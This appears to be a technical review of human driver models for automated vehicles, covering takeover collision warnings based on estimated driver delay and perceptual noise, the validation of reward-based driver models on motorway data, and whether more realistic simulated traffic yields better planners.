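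Looming aversion lowers the simulated driver's reward by c × tanh(1/TTC) at each 0.1-second step, where c is the strength of the aversion and TTC is the time to collision in seconds. The tanh function leaves small numbers almost unchanged and never exceeds 1. Four seconds from a collision, a driver with c = 1 loses about 0.24 per step and a driver with c = 10 loses about 2.4. Travelling along the centre of the lane at 100 km/h earns 1.1 per step, so the first driver has little reason to slow down yet, while the second is losing more than they gain.

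A neural network learned to drive under these conditions by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. It practised on computer-generated straight motorways and did not rely on recordings of people. During the first half of training, the four quantities were switched off, so the network learned to drive like someone without these limitations. During the second half, it received the four values as inputs, and these changed to new random values every half second. Training lasted 100 million steps, or about 116 days of simulated driving.

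Because the network receives the four values, it can compensate for them. For example, a simulated driver with a delay of 1.5 seconds can learn to leave a longer gap. The model therefore assumes that drivers know their own limits, but people who have just put down a phone may not realise how slow they are, and so may not leave a longer gap.

### From half a second of driving to a warning

During a real takeover the network stays fixed, and the system estimates only the four quantities. It uses a particle filter, like the one in the collision model, but here each of the 20 particles is a candidate description of the driver. The candidates start spread across the ranges in the table. The system then repeats these steps every tenth of a second:

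1. It changes each candidate slightly at random, because the driver's state may have changed.
2. For each candidate, it starts a simulation from where the car was half a second ago and lets the simulated driver continue to the present.
3. It compares the simulated movement with the real one and gives more weight to candidates that came close.
4. If a few candidates hold most of the weight, it replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones.
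5. It averages the candidates by weight and simulates the next three seconds with that average. If the simulation ends in a collision, it issues a warning.

Suppose the real driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared throughout the half second. One candidate does the same, while another has a long delay and is still coasting. After five steps, the coasting car is 3 metres per second too fast. If the filter allows for speed errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, the coasting candidate has 14% of the matching candidate's weight. After three such updates, it has less than 0.3%.

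The filter averages the evidence from the five readings in each window. Each reading appears in five successive windows, so adding its evidence in full each time would count it five times.

The method needs very little data from the driver because it has already learned in training how cars move, where lanes are and why people avoid collisions. The recording is needed only to estimate which of the 20 candidates are more likely, and each update builds on the previous ones.

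The model estimates only four quantities and treats drivers as identical in every other respect. For example, it assumes that they all want to travel at 100 km/h. If a driver would rather pass a work zone at 80, the filter can attribute the early braking only to the four quantities, and will probably estimate that the driver is very averse to looming. Leaving effort out of the tracking models caused a similar error, because its effects were attributed to poor eyesight. Twenty candidates are also few for four unknowns, since dividing each range into a high and a low half already gives 16 combinations.

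### A work zone at 100 km/h

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 41 people aged 20 to 35, averaging 23. Participants sat in the cockpit of a production car surrounded by projected images. The automation drove at 100 km/h towards a work zone that blocked the leftmost lane of a motorway, and the driver had to brake and move right into traffic cruising at 80 km/h. Pressing the brake pedal switched the automation off and gave the driver full control.

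Before each takeover, participants watched the road, watched a video, played the game *2048* on a phone or read a book. The takeover request came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before the work zone (111 to 278 metres). It was quiet or loud, came with or without a visual banner, and sometimes included an explanation of the danger. The researchers also varied traffic density.

Each participant completed 32 trials in about two hours, a balanced subset of the 128 needed to test every combination of prior activity, warning time and type of request. This gave a total of 1,312 takeovers.

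The 200 collisions that Sun and colleagues analysed were 57.3% of the total, so about 349 takeovers, or 27%, ended in a collision. In the 2021 study, 11 of 256 drives (4%) did. The new experiment therefore provides many failures to study, but its collision rate is not a reliable estimate of how often takeovers fail on the road. After the first few trials, the participants also knew what to expect.

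### Collisions the model foresaw

For each of the 200 collisions, Sun and colleagues recorded when each method first predicted a collision within the next three seconds. The table gives the percentage of collisions that each method predicted at least 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds in advance.

| Method | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with the four quantities updated | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
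| Network without the four quantities | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| All vehicles keep their speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

The network without the four quantities predicts what a capable driver would do next, so it predicts a collision only when such a driver could hardly avoid one. Any model of a less capable driver should warn earlier, even if the four quantities stayed fixed. Sun and colleagues didn't test a version with the quantities fixed at average values, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from adapting to the driver.

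The test also contained no safe takeovers, so it can't measure false alarms. A system that warned constantly would have scored 100% in every column. The system makes ten predictions a second, so if each of the 90 predictions in a nine-second takeover had an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, about 60% of safe takeovers would trigger at least one. Running the system on the roughly 960 takeovers that ended safely would give its false-alarm rate.

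Sun and colleagues report the size of their prediction errors for a single takeover, chosen at random from those that ended in a collision. The driver had eight seconds' warning and took over after about one second, 190 metres before the work zone. From about four seconds after the takeover, the three-second predictions were within 3 metres of the car's actual position and within 1 metre per second of its speed.

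This driver slowed down, began moving to the right after 100 metres, and hit a car coming from behind in the next lane 9.4 seconds after taking over. The driver averaged about 55 km/h until the collision, well below the speed of the surrounding traffic. The system first predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before it happened, 0.8 seconds earlier than the network without the four quantities.

At about the same time, the estimates of near noise and delay began to rise. Sun and colleagues conclude that the driver misjudged the car behind and then accelerated too hesitantly. Alternatively, the driver may never have checked the mirror. The model cannot represent a driver who did not look, so this would appear in the filter's estimates as noise or delay.

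### What the eye tracking can confirm

To test whether the estimates reflect the driver's mental state, Sun and colleagues compared them with eye movements. They checked whether unusual eye movements occurred when an estimate was in the top 10% of its values for that session. For the two noise estimates, they looked for unusually scattered or concentrated gaze and for short or unstable fixations. For looming aversion, they looked for very fast eye movements and rapid changes in pupil size.

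On average, more than 75% of the high-noise periods and about 66% of the periods of high looming aversion overlapped with unusual eye movements. About half of the periods of unusual eye movements had no counterpart in the noise estimates, and an average of about 40% had none in the looming aversion estimates.

Any overlap counted as a match, however brief, and the researchers did not calculate how many matches would occur by chance. Their rule for gaze labels the lowest 10% and highest 25% of values as unusual, which together make up 35% of the driving time. If these periods are evenly spaced and last one second each, a randomly placed one-second period would overlap with one of them 70% of the time. Adding unstable fixations would raise that figure, so an average of just over 75% may be no better than chance.

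The evidence for looming aversion is somewhat stronger. Its two criteria probably cover no more than about a fifth of the time, for which the same calculation gives a chance level of 40%, compared with the reported 66%. The true chance level depends on how long the periods were and how they were spaced. Sun and colleagues could measure it by pairing each takeover's estimates with the eye recording from a different takeover by the same person.

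Even a match rate well above chance would have more than one explanation. A driver about to change lanes looks at the mirrors, which scatters the gaze, and then steers, which gives the filter new evidence and can change its estimates. The scattered gaze and the changed estimates would coincide even in a fully alert driver.

The collision described above gives another reason for doubt. Sun and colleagues say it contained little evidence about far noise, because the important vehicles were close. Yet all five periods of high estimated far noise coincided with unusual eye movements, compared with two of three for near noise. If the driving hardly constrains the far-noise estimate, that estimate should not match the driver's eye movements better than the near-noise estimate does, unless matches are easy to obtain.

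The match rates were similar across traffic densities, prior activities and warning times. Sun and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but matches that arose by chance would be just as stable. It would be more informative to test whether the estimates themselves differed between conditions, for example whether the estimated delay was longer after a phone game than after watching the road. This test matters most for delay, because the researchers did not compare their delay estimates with the eye data.

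### Late because of delay or because of noise

A driver may respond late because they are slow to act or because they see poorly. In the model, sensory noise slows the response by lowering K, the weight that the Kalman filter gives each glimpse. If the standard deviation of the sensory noise is ten times that of the target's random steps, K is about 0.095, and correcting 63% of an error takes ten glimpses, or one second at ten glimpses a second.

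A driver with noisy perception and a driver with perfect sight but a one-second delay would both be late. The first would begin at once and respond gradually, while the second would do nothing for a second and then respond fully. These patterns are easy to distinguish with many responses. But in the first three seconds of a takeover, a driver may brake only once and perhaps begin to steer, and pressing the pedal slowly can make an abrupt decision look gradual.

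If a driver's delay is half a second or longer, the driver chose every action in the half-second window before the window began. Candidates with delays of one second and two seconds then differ only in which earlier decisions they are still carrying out, so the comparison depends on the simulation's assumptions about those decisions. The participants and the simulated drivers also used different simulation software. If the brakes in the experiment took effect more slowly than those in the model, the filter could wrongly count the difference as driver delay.

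Noise is also hard to estimate because the model applies it only to judgements about other vehicles. The simulated driver knows exactly where fixed obstacles are, including the work zone. When a person is braking for the work zone and no other vehicle affects their choices, their driving contains no information about either type of noise, so the estimates drift at random until another vehicle does.

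A few seconds of data are probably enough to show that a driver is responding late, but not why. The reason may not matter for a collision warning. If a noisy driver and a slow driver would both be in the path of the same car in three seconds, the prediction is right whichever explanation the filter rates as more likely. The reason does matter when the system chooses a remedy, as in the tracking example.

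### A session that varied too little

A longer recording doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) models when people choose to use automation. Sixteen people drove a simulated city route with automation they could switch on and off. The automation never failed, though participants didn't know this. The simulation paused at some intersections so they could rate their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload.

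The model has twelve parameters per person. Each of the three ratings follows an equation like this one for workload:

W(next second) = a × W(now) + b × d + c

Here d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The parameter a sets how slowly workload changes. A temporary rise in workload halves in about 14 seconds when a is 0.95 and in 69 seconds when a is 0.99. The remaining three parameters are thresholds. The model predicts that a person uses the automation when trust or workload is above its threshold, or when perceived risk is below its threshold.

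When the model was fitted to the whole session, it reproduced all three ratings to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for nine people. For 13 people, its predictions of whether the automation was on were correct more than 80% of the time. This accuracy figure can be misleading. For one participant, the model predicted no switching and was still correct 90% of the time, because the person spent 90% of the time in the same mode.

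For the seven people whom the model described well on both measures, Jeevanandam and Jain then estimated the parameters from the first half of each session and predicted the second half. Only one person's ratings stayed within 0.1. For participant 1, who had reported the same workload throughout the first half, the on-off prediction was 41% accurate, compared with 91% when the model had been fitted to the whole session.

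If someone always reports a workload of 0.4, the equation fits the data perfectly for any value of a, with b equal to zero and c equal to 0.4 × (1 − a). The first half therefore contained no information about how quickly this person's workload changes, and the model could only predict that it would stay at 0.4.

When the data varied, a small amount was enough. After seven ratings and about five minutes of driving from participant 3, the model predicted all three of the driver's takeovers in the second half. The Delft experiment added gusts to the road to guarantee variation, but a car cannot disturb its driver this way during an emergency. It could instead learn from ordinary driving earlier in the trip, or from previous takeovers, and begin with a narrower range of candidates. This would help with stable traits, such as how strongly a driver reacts to looming, but less with a delay caused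 by reading a book just before the takeover.

### When the car should step in

A system that predicts a collision can warn the driver or act on its own. A warning is useful only if the driver has time to respond. In 19.5% of the 200 collisions, the system did not warn at least one second ahead, so a driver who takes one second to respond could not have used the warning. In 41.5%, it did not warn at least two seconds ahead. In these cases the car would have to brake or steer itself, which would require a much more certain prediction that the driver was going to fail than a warning does.

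How sure it needs to be depends on the costs. If an unnecessary intervention costs F and a missed collision costs M, intervening is worthwhile when

probability of a collision > F / (F + M)

If a missed collision is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary beep, the system should warn the driver when the probability of a collision reaches about 2%. Unnecessary hard braking with traffic close behind is much more dangerous than a beep. If a missed collision is five times as bad as unnecessary braking, the car should wait to brake until the probability reaches 17%.

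Sun and colleagues' system simulates the future with the average of the 20 candidates and gives a yes or a no rather than such a probability. Simulating the future for each candidate separately would give a rough estimate of it. If three of 20 equally likely candidates collided, the probability would be 15%, which would justify a warning but not quite hard braking, even if the average candidate got through safely. Kim and colleagues' lane-keeping controller used uncertainty in a similar way, keeping a larger margin when the recordings left more values plausible. The drawback is more computation, which had already limited Sun and colleagues to testing 200 collisions.

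False alarms matter more on real roads than in the experiment because dangerous takeovers are rarer there. Suppose a system detects 89.5% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe takeovers. In the experiment, it would have given about 312 correct warnings and 48 false ones. If one in 1,000 takeovers on real roads were heading for a collision, it would give about 9 correct warnings and 500 false ones in 10,000 takeovers.

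Drivers may learn to ignore such a system. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, when people had to ask an in-car assistant for information, they complied with its takeover requests less often if the information was correct 67% of the time than if it was always correct. When the assistant told them what was happening and why without being asked, its accuracy made no difference to how often they complied. Takeover requests can also add to a driver's mental load, and urgent sounds can make takeovers worse, according to *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, a review of the field.

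Sun and colleagues propose a different form of help for each quantity. If near noise rises, the car should simplify its display, recommend larger safety margins and ask for more confirmation before a lane change. If delay rises, the automation could keep control briefly, limit the accelerator or prepare the brakes. If looming aversion is high, the driver needs a clearer view of distances. *Personalizing Driver Safety Interfaces via Driver Cognitive Factors Inference* (2024) also aims to match the interface to the driver, but infers the relevant traits with a neural network whose internal quantities have no predefined meaning.

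A wrong estimate can do harm in either direction.

| Quantity | Estimate too high | Estimate too low |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The car holds on to control when the driver is ready, and the two may work against each other | The car hands over to someone who cannot act in time |
| Near or far noise | The car discourages a lane change into a safe gap | The car lets the driver move into a gap that is too small |
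| Looming aversion | The car expects the driver to brake early and waits too long | The car brakes although the driver was about to |

Even a correct estimate of the driver's state can lead to the wrong help. In the collision with the car from behind, the estimated delay was rising, so the driver's own car might have limited the accelerator or prepared the brakes when the driver needed to speed up. The choice of help has to depend on where the danger is as well as on the driver's state.

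Sun and colleagues plan to test assistance based on these estimates. Once the car begins to help, the filter will have to separate the car's actions from the driver's, as must a steering assistant that is refitted while it shares the wheel. If the filter counts the automation's braking as the driver's, the estimated delay will fall, and the system may withdraw its help while the driver still needs it.

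## Planning around other drivers: whether a better-fitting model makes a better automated car

The takeover system that Sun and colleagues tested monitors its own driver and can record their steering and braking. An automated car has much less data on the people in other cars. It may observe someone for only a few seconds before it has to choose whether to pull in ahead of them, and what that person does next depends partly on the automated car. Engineers have designed interaction-aware controllers for this situation. These controllers use a driver model to predict how the other person would respond to each possible manoeuvre, then choose the one with the best predicted outcome.

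Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) note in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* that researchers had demonstrated these controllers only in simplified simulations and had rarely checked their driver models against real driving. They rebuilt the driver model from an influential controller that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published in 2018 and fitted it to traffic on German motorways.

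### One lane change per simulated driver

The recordings come from highD, a public data set filmed with drones. Each vehicle crosses about 416 metres of road and stays in view for about 14 seconds. Siebinga and colleagues used every vehicle that made a single lane change to the left, 5,581 in all. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model has no term for that rule. They treated each lane change as a different person's and fitted a separate simulated driver to it, so each fit used one demonstration.

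The simulated driver chooses the actions that maximise a reward:

reward = θ₁ × (speed − desired speed)² + θ₂ × lane centre + θ₃ × road edge + θ₄ × closeness to other cars

The four terms are the same for every driver, and only the weights θ₁ to θ₄ are fitted to the recording. The desired speed is the highest speed the vehicle reached while in view. Closeness is a bell-shaped function centred on each other car, long in the direction of travel and narrow across the road. Inverse optimal control finds the weights under which the recorded path is most probable. The simulated driver then plans only five video frames ahead, which is 0.2 seconds, or about 6 metres at the average speed of 107 km/h.

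The fit failed for 2,302 of the recordings, or 41%. In nearly all of these cases, the procedure pushed θ₁ above zero, which would mean that the driver liked being away from the desired speed. A driver who was stuck behind a lorry for most of the recording and sped up only at the end would probably produce this result. Siebinga and colleagues discarded these recordings, which left 3,279 simulated drivers, the ones the model could fit most easily.

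### Crashes that the fit did not show

Siebinga and colleagues put each simulated driver back at the start of the lane change they had fitted it to and gave it exact knowledge of where all the other cars would go, which they call a best case for the model. They compared the model with human drivers on two levels. The tactical level is which manoeuvre a driver makes, such as changing lanes or staying behind the car ahead. The operational level is how the driver carries it out, such as how much space they leave.

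| Manoeuvre | Simulated drivers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 40.2% | 100% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 15.0% | 0% |

The simulated drivers that did change lanes left less time to collision than people did. At the moment of crossing the line, the inverse of time to collision averaged 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the model, equivalent to times to collision of about 5.3 and 2.1 seconds. The two groups still overlapped a lot, since this difference is only about 0.3 standard deviations. The simulated drivers that stayed in their lane mostly closed in on the car ahead and tailgated it, whereas people's gaps fluctuate around a steady value.

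The closeness term explains many of the collisions. Suppose a driver is 30 metres behind a lorry that is 10 metres per second slower, and moves left to a position 10 metres behind a car travelling at the driver's own speed. The lorry is three seconds from a collision, while the car on the left poses no danger. But closeness depends only on distance. If the hill has a standard deviation of 15 metres along the road and 1.4 metres across it, and the lanes are 4 metres wide, closeness is 15% of its maximum in the right-hand lane and 80% in the left. The recorded move therefore looks like a mistake unless the driver hardly cares about closeness, so the fit returns a θ₄ near zero. With that weight, the simulated driver still gains nothing from moving left and has almost no reason to brake, so it stays in its lane and hits the lorry.

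Siebinga and colleagues point out that fitting made a poor reward function worse. They would have expected the function to mistime lane changes with hand-picked weights, but when fitted to careful drivers, it did not penalize crashing.

A score based on distance can miss this kind of failure. If a person passes a lorry with a metre to spare and the simulated driver drifts a metre closer, the error is only a metre but the prediction is a collision. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a similar problem in a network that drives a simulated car. The network's planned paths were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 metres) than in drives it completed (2.0 metres).

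One demonstration is very little data, but Siebinga and colleagues doubt that more would have helped much, because better weights would not fix a term that ignores speed. They recommend replacing that term with one based on time to collision, but did not test this. Other parts of the design could also have caused crashes. In 0.2 seconds, a car closing at 10 metres per second gets only 2 metres nearer, so the simulated driver can barely plan for a crash that is three seconds away. The reward also does not penalize hard acceleration, and the limit taken from the data allowed up to 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration due to gravity. The study shows that this combination of design choices fails, but does not show which change would fix it.

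### The same kind of controller among people

Siebinga and colleagues did not put the fitted model into a controller, so they could not say how much its errors would matter on the road. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) later tested a lightly modified version of the Sadigh controller with people. Twenty participants took part in pairs, wearing virtual reality headsets, and drove 40 trials each. In half of their trials they merged onto a motorway, and in the other half they were already on it while the other car merged. The researchers told them that the other participant always drove the other car, but in half of the trials it was automated.

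Collisions occurred in 11 of 400 trials with the automated car and 3 of 400 with another person, but Scarì and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. People's reactions differed more clearly. They looked at the automated car for longer, which the researchers take as a sign of higher workload, and they felt safe less often at the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of some colours behaved differently, without knowing that the colours marked the automated cars. One complained that the green car seemed unable to decide whether to accelerate or stop.

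A poor driver model could explain these results, but the researchers also had to choose new weights for the automated car's own reward, and a badly chosen weight could make the car hesitate too. Comparing two driver models in the same controller would distinguish between these explanations.

### Learning to merge ahead of someone

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, made that kind of comparison, though with a simulated person. It is an early result, with small networks and one driving task, but it directly varies what the automated car assumes about people and how much data it gets. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

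The automated car drives in the middle of three lanes, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead. A person is driving slightly behind it, in the left or middle lane. The automated car gets the highest reward if it merges in front of the person, who then slows down to make room. If it waits for the person to pass, it loses time. The car therefore does better on this task if it can predict how its movements will influence the other driver.

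The simulated person maximises a reward for making progress, keeping to the lane, staying on the road, driving smoothly and avoiding other cars. The person also knows the automated car's plan, which Swamy and colleagues admit is a very strong assumption. They compared three approaches. A goal-based model assumes that the person maximises such a reward and estimates the reward's weights. A black-box model is a neural network that learns to predict the person's actions without assuming any goals. A model-free learner doesn't predict the person and finds out by trial and error which of its own actions work well. The goal-based and black-box models both started with data from the person driving alone.

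| What the automated car learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| Goal-based model, recordings of the person near a car at constant speed | Merged ahead before seeing any interaction, then improved |
| Black-box model, the same recordings | Never learned to merge ahead |
| Black-box model, data from its own driving | Never learned to merge ahead |
| Black-box model, data that included ideal merges | Caught up with the goal-based model, but needed about ten times as much data |
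| No model, trial and error | Needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse |

The goal-based model had an advantage before it was trained on any interaction because it included the assumption that people avoid collisions. The automated car could use it to predict that a person would slow down if the car moved in front of them. The black-box model had been trained only on data from a person driving alone, so it predicted that the person would not slow down, and the automated car let them pass.

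Collecting more data did not correct this. The automated car never tried to merge ahead, so its data contained no examples of people making room. The successful black-box version was given examples of ideal merges, which Swamy and colleagues could produce only because they already knew how the simulated person behaved. The paper is inconsistent about how well this version did. According to the text, it matched the goal-based model, but according to a caption, it still waited for the person to pass on average.

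In the comparison of car-following models, by contrast, a cloned network without memory matched real positions better than the active inference model did. The car-following recordings contained all the behavior the network needed to copy, whereas the merging recordings lacked the useful response. A structured model is therefore most likely to help when the automated car has to act toward other drivers in ways the recorded drivers never experienced.

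### Wrong predictions that helped

In the main comparison, the goal-based model had exactly the right assumptions about the person, which no model of a real driver will have. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the simulated person in eight ways. One version had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and one panicked and stopped when another car came close behind. Another aggressively tried to stay ahead of the automated car.

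With little data, the automated car earned more reward with the goal-based model against every version of the other driver that Swamy and colleagues report. With more data, the black-box model caught up in most cases but never overtook the goal-based one, although they had expected it to. When they trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the changed versions, the goal-based model usually did better.

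With the aggressive person, the goal-based model wrongly predicted that the person would slow down, so the automated car merged ahead. Merging earned more reward over the whole drive, but the planner looked only a short way into the future, and with a correct prediction the merge would have scored too low for the car to attempt it. The error in the driver model therefore made up for the planner's short lookahead.

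The automated car expected a driver who was trying to keep it out to give way, so it pushed in front. That earned a high reward in the simulation, where making progress counted for a lot, but the same mistake on a road could end in a crash. The mistake also made up for the planner's short look-ahead, a benefit it would not have had with a planner that looked further ahead.

### A smaller error, but no safer car

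Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, studied the link between prediction and planning with much larger networks. They connected each of six learned predictors, including cut-down versions of three well-known ones, to two planners. The single-plan planner uses only the most probable future of each other road user. The contingency planner prepares for several futures and delays committing to one as long as possible. They tested each combination on 50 difficult scenes from nuPlan, a driving simulator built on about 1,300 hours of recorded traffic.

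| Predictor | Adjustable numbers | Average prediction error in the simulator | Score and collisions, single plan | Score and collisions, contingency plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | none | 0 m | 0.75, 12% | 0.88, 2% |
| MTR | 65.2 million | 0.94 m | 0.70, 12% | 0.82, 8% |
| MTR, cut down | 9.3 million | 0.98 m | 0.70, 16% | 0.85, 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 0.87 m | 0.65, 14% | 0.84, 6% |
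| Current motion continues | none | 1.5 to 2.9 m | 0.70, 18% | 0.75, 4% |

With the single-plan planner, the car did as well by assuming that everyone would keep moving as they were as it did by using a network with 65 million parameters. Even with perfect knowledge of the future, it crashed in 6 of 50 scenes. Replacing the planner cut that to one. Better prediction helped the contingency planner, but only up to a point, since the car drove about as well with any prediction error below about 1.3 metres.

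With 50 scenes, collision rates of 8% and 2% are four collisions and one, so the cut-down network may not really be better than the full one. The finding that greater accuracy eventually stops helping is more secure, because it holds across several predictors. Bouzidi and colleagues also found that when predictions jumped between different futures from one moment to the next, the single-plan planner had to keep changing course. Displacement error does not measure these jumps.

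*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reached a related conclusion two years earlier, that a predictor's accuracy on fixed recordings is a poor indicator of how well a car will drive with it, and that its accuracy while the car is driving is a much better one.

Bouzidi and colleagues had the other road users replay their recorded movements so that every predictor faced the same traffic, which meant that nobody reacted to the automated car. A predictor that assumes everyone carries on would have failed in Swamy's merging task, because the car had to make someone change their behaviour. The limit of 1.3 metres therefore applies to predicting where others will go, and an engineer can't use it to decide how accurately a model must predict their response to a merge.

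### Practising against simulated drivers

A driver model can predict what people on the road will do, and it can also stand in for them while an automated car learns to drive. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, asked whether the most realistic models are the best ones to train with. They fitted driver models to 40 of the 60 highD recordings, then used reinforcement learning to train an automated car on a simulated three-lane motorway among 20 cars controlled by one model at a time. The automated car was rewarded for driving fast without crashing.

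Three of the eight models combined a traditional traffic rule for keeping a distance, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, with a rule for changing lanes. Three were neural networks trained to copy recorded actions. The other two moved at random, as a control.

| Driver model | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road | Difference from recorded driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps rule | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
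| Krauß rule | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.06% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Simple cloned network | 63% | 75% | 0.03 |
| Network with several possible actions | 49% | 41% | 0.10 |
| Network with attention to other cars | 45% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Random movement | 91% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Random movement, wider range | 98% | 87% | 0.06 |

The last column compares how often each speed, acceleration, distance and closing speed occurs in the simulated and recorded traffic, and averages the four results, with zero being a perfect match. By this measure, cars that swerve at random and nearly always crash are more like human drivers than cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, which almost never crash. The measure doesn't account for whether the values occur at sensible moments, just as a distance score doesn't account for whether a path hits a lorry.

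To see whether any such measure could pick a good practice partner, Jiang and colleagues calculated its regret:

regret = (best reward − reward with the chosen model) / (best reward − worst reward)

If practising with the best model earns the car 25 points, the worst earns 15 and the model that the measure ranks highest earns 20, the regret is 0.5. To calculate the rewards, they tested each trained car against all eight models, refitted to the 20 remaining recordings, and averaged the results. They did the same with six models of a person for a second task, in which a robot takes an object from the person's hand.

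No measure worked in every case. The averaged difference in the table had a regret of 0 in driving because it ranked the simple cloned network first, and that network was the best or nearly the best practice partner. This success looks partly like luck, because the measure ranked the randomly moving cars, which were poor practice partners, second and third. In the handover task its regret was 1, the worst possible. The Fréchet distance, a common measure of how far apart two sets of data are, had a regret of 0.85 in driving and 1 in handovers when the researchers summarised movements by their main patterns of variation. Results also changed with how they summarised the movements.

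Training a car with the same driver model used in the test did not always give the best result. When tested among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, a car trained with that model scored 26.9 on average, lower than cars trained with any of the other five non-random models. Cars trained among the three rule-based models tended to do badly among the cloned networks, while cars trained among the networks did well among the rule-based models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that erratic drivers make training harder and so produce a more robust car, provided that their behaviour still follows some pattern. Random driving made training harder still, but the car learned little from it.

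This recent evidence does not show that realism is unimportant for driving among people, because no people took part in the test. Two of the eight test models moved at random, so a quarter of each car's final score came from dealing with traffic unlike any on real roads. A car that had practised with erratic partners had an advantage in such a test. Jiang and colleagues defend testing across all the models because real drivers vary and may differ from those in training. That justifies including varied drivers, but the random ones probably go too far. Their baseline for choosing a model at random is the average regret of all the measures, so a measure that beats it is better than a typical measure but not necessarily better than chance.

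### Accuracy where it counts

Markkula and Dogar offer a principle that helps explain much of this. A model of people has to be accurate about an aspect of behaviour only to the extent that the interaction's success is sensitive to it. They count safety, performance and the person's satisfaction as success.

They describe human behaviour with two envelopes. The feasible envelope contains everything a person could do and still manage the task, and the preferred envelope, inside it, contains what the person would like to do. A driver who has to brake a little harder than usual for a merging car has left the preferred envelope and will be annoyed. A driver who would need a superhuman reaction time to avoid a crash has left the feasible envelope. The model has to be good enough to keep the robot from pushing people out of either envelope.

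The abilities a model of human behavior needs depend on the task. When a robot helps someone make tea, the person has to guess which object the robot is reaching for, so the robot needs a model of how people interpret its movements. It does not need a model of the person's arms, although a robot that hands over plates from a dish rack would need one. For driving behind another car, Markkula and Dogar think a model may only need to cover the normal range of speeds and gaps, along with the occasional late reaction. For merging, they expect it also to need steady goals, signals, responses to other people's signals, and local norms. They present this as a hypothesis and suggest testing it by removing one ability from a model at a time, as Schumann and colleagues later did with their collision-avoidance model.

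The experiments mostly support the principle. The last few centimetres of prediction accuracy did not improve driving with the networks that Bouzidi and colleagues tested. The goal-based model did well in the merging task because it correctly predicted that people make room, and the car's plan depended on that. Swamy and colleagues first tried a task in which the automated car came up behind someone to make them move out of its lane. Nearly any prediction led to the right plan, so they switched to a task where predicting the person's response mattered.

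This principle is hard to apply, partly because an interaction's sensitivity depends on the planner as well as the task. A more accurate predictor helped the contingency planner but made little difference to the single-plan planner, so an engineer who replaces the planner has to work out again which errors matter. With the aggressive driver, the automated car was sensitive to how far the person would give way, yet it scored higher with a wrong prediction than with a right one. An engineer can use sensitivity to decide which predictions to examine, but making those predictions more accurate may not improve the score.

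Siebinga and colleagues' simulated drivers show that a model can also fail by including the right aspects of behaviour but representing one of them wrongly. Their reward function included collision avoidance, which is clearly important, but it measured danger by distance instead of time. The model's fit did not reveal this problem, which appeared only when the simulated drivers began to drive.

### Why some engineers want realism across the board

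A planner searches for the actions that bring the highest reward, so it is likely to find any weakness in the simulated traffic. An engineer may not know in advance which errors it will exploit. For example, simulated drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model respond only to the car ahead in their own lane. They ignore a car trying to move in from the side, then brake too hard once it has. A planner tested among them can learn to cut in without ever meeting a driver who closes the gap.

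*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced these drivers in nuPlan with SMART, a network that learned to drive from recorded traffic, and retested 14 planners. Nearly all overall scores fell, although many planners did better in lane changes and turns. In the most difficult scenes, the learned planners failed abruptly, while the rule-based ones got worse gradually.

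*nuPlan-R* (2025) describes a similar replacement with a different learned traffic model. Scores here run from 0 to 100.

| What drove the car | Ordinary scenes, rule-based traffic | Ordinary scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, rule-based traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
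| PlanTF, a learned planner | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |

In hard scenes, the rule-based planner wins by 15 points in rule-based traffic and loses by 6 in learned traffic, so a company's choice between the two would depend on the simulator. The best argument for learned traffic is the first row, where a path that a real person drove among real people scores only 76 when the simulated drivers follow rules, presumably because they do not make room as the real ones did. The two studies disagree on whether learned planners gain or lose from the switch to learned traffic, so "more realistic" traffic is not yet a single standard that gives consistent results.

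Learned traffic is also unrealistic in some ways that matter. In the tests by Hagedorn and colleagues, SMART always made its most probable next move so that tests could be repeated exactly, which left out drivers who do something improbable, such as braking late. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) reports that existing simulators produce less realistic traffic when one car follows its own path, as an automated car does when it is trained or tested, than when they control every vehicle. The usual benchmarks do not cover this case, and the paper proposes two new measures that do.

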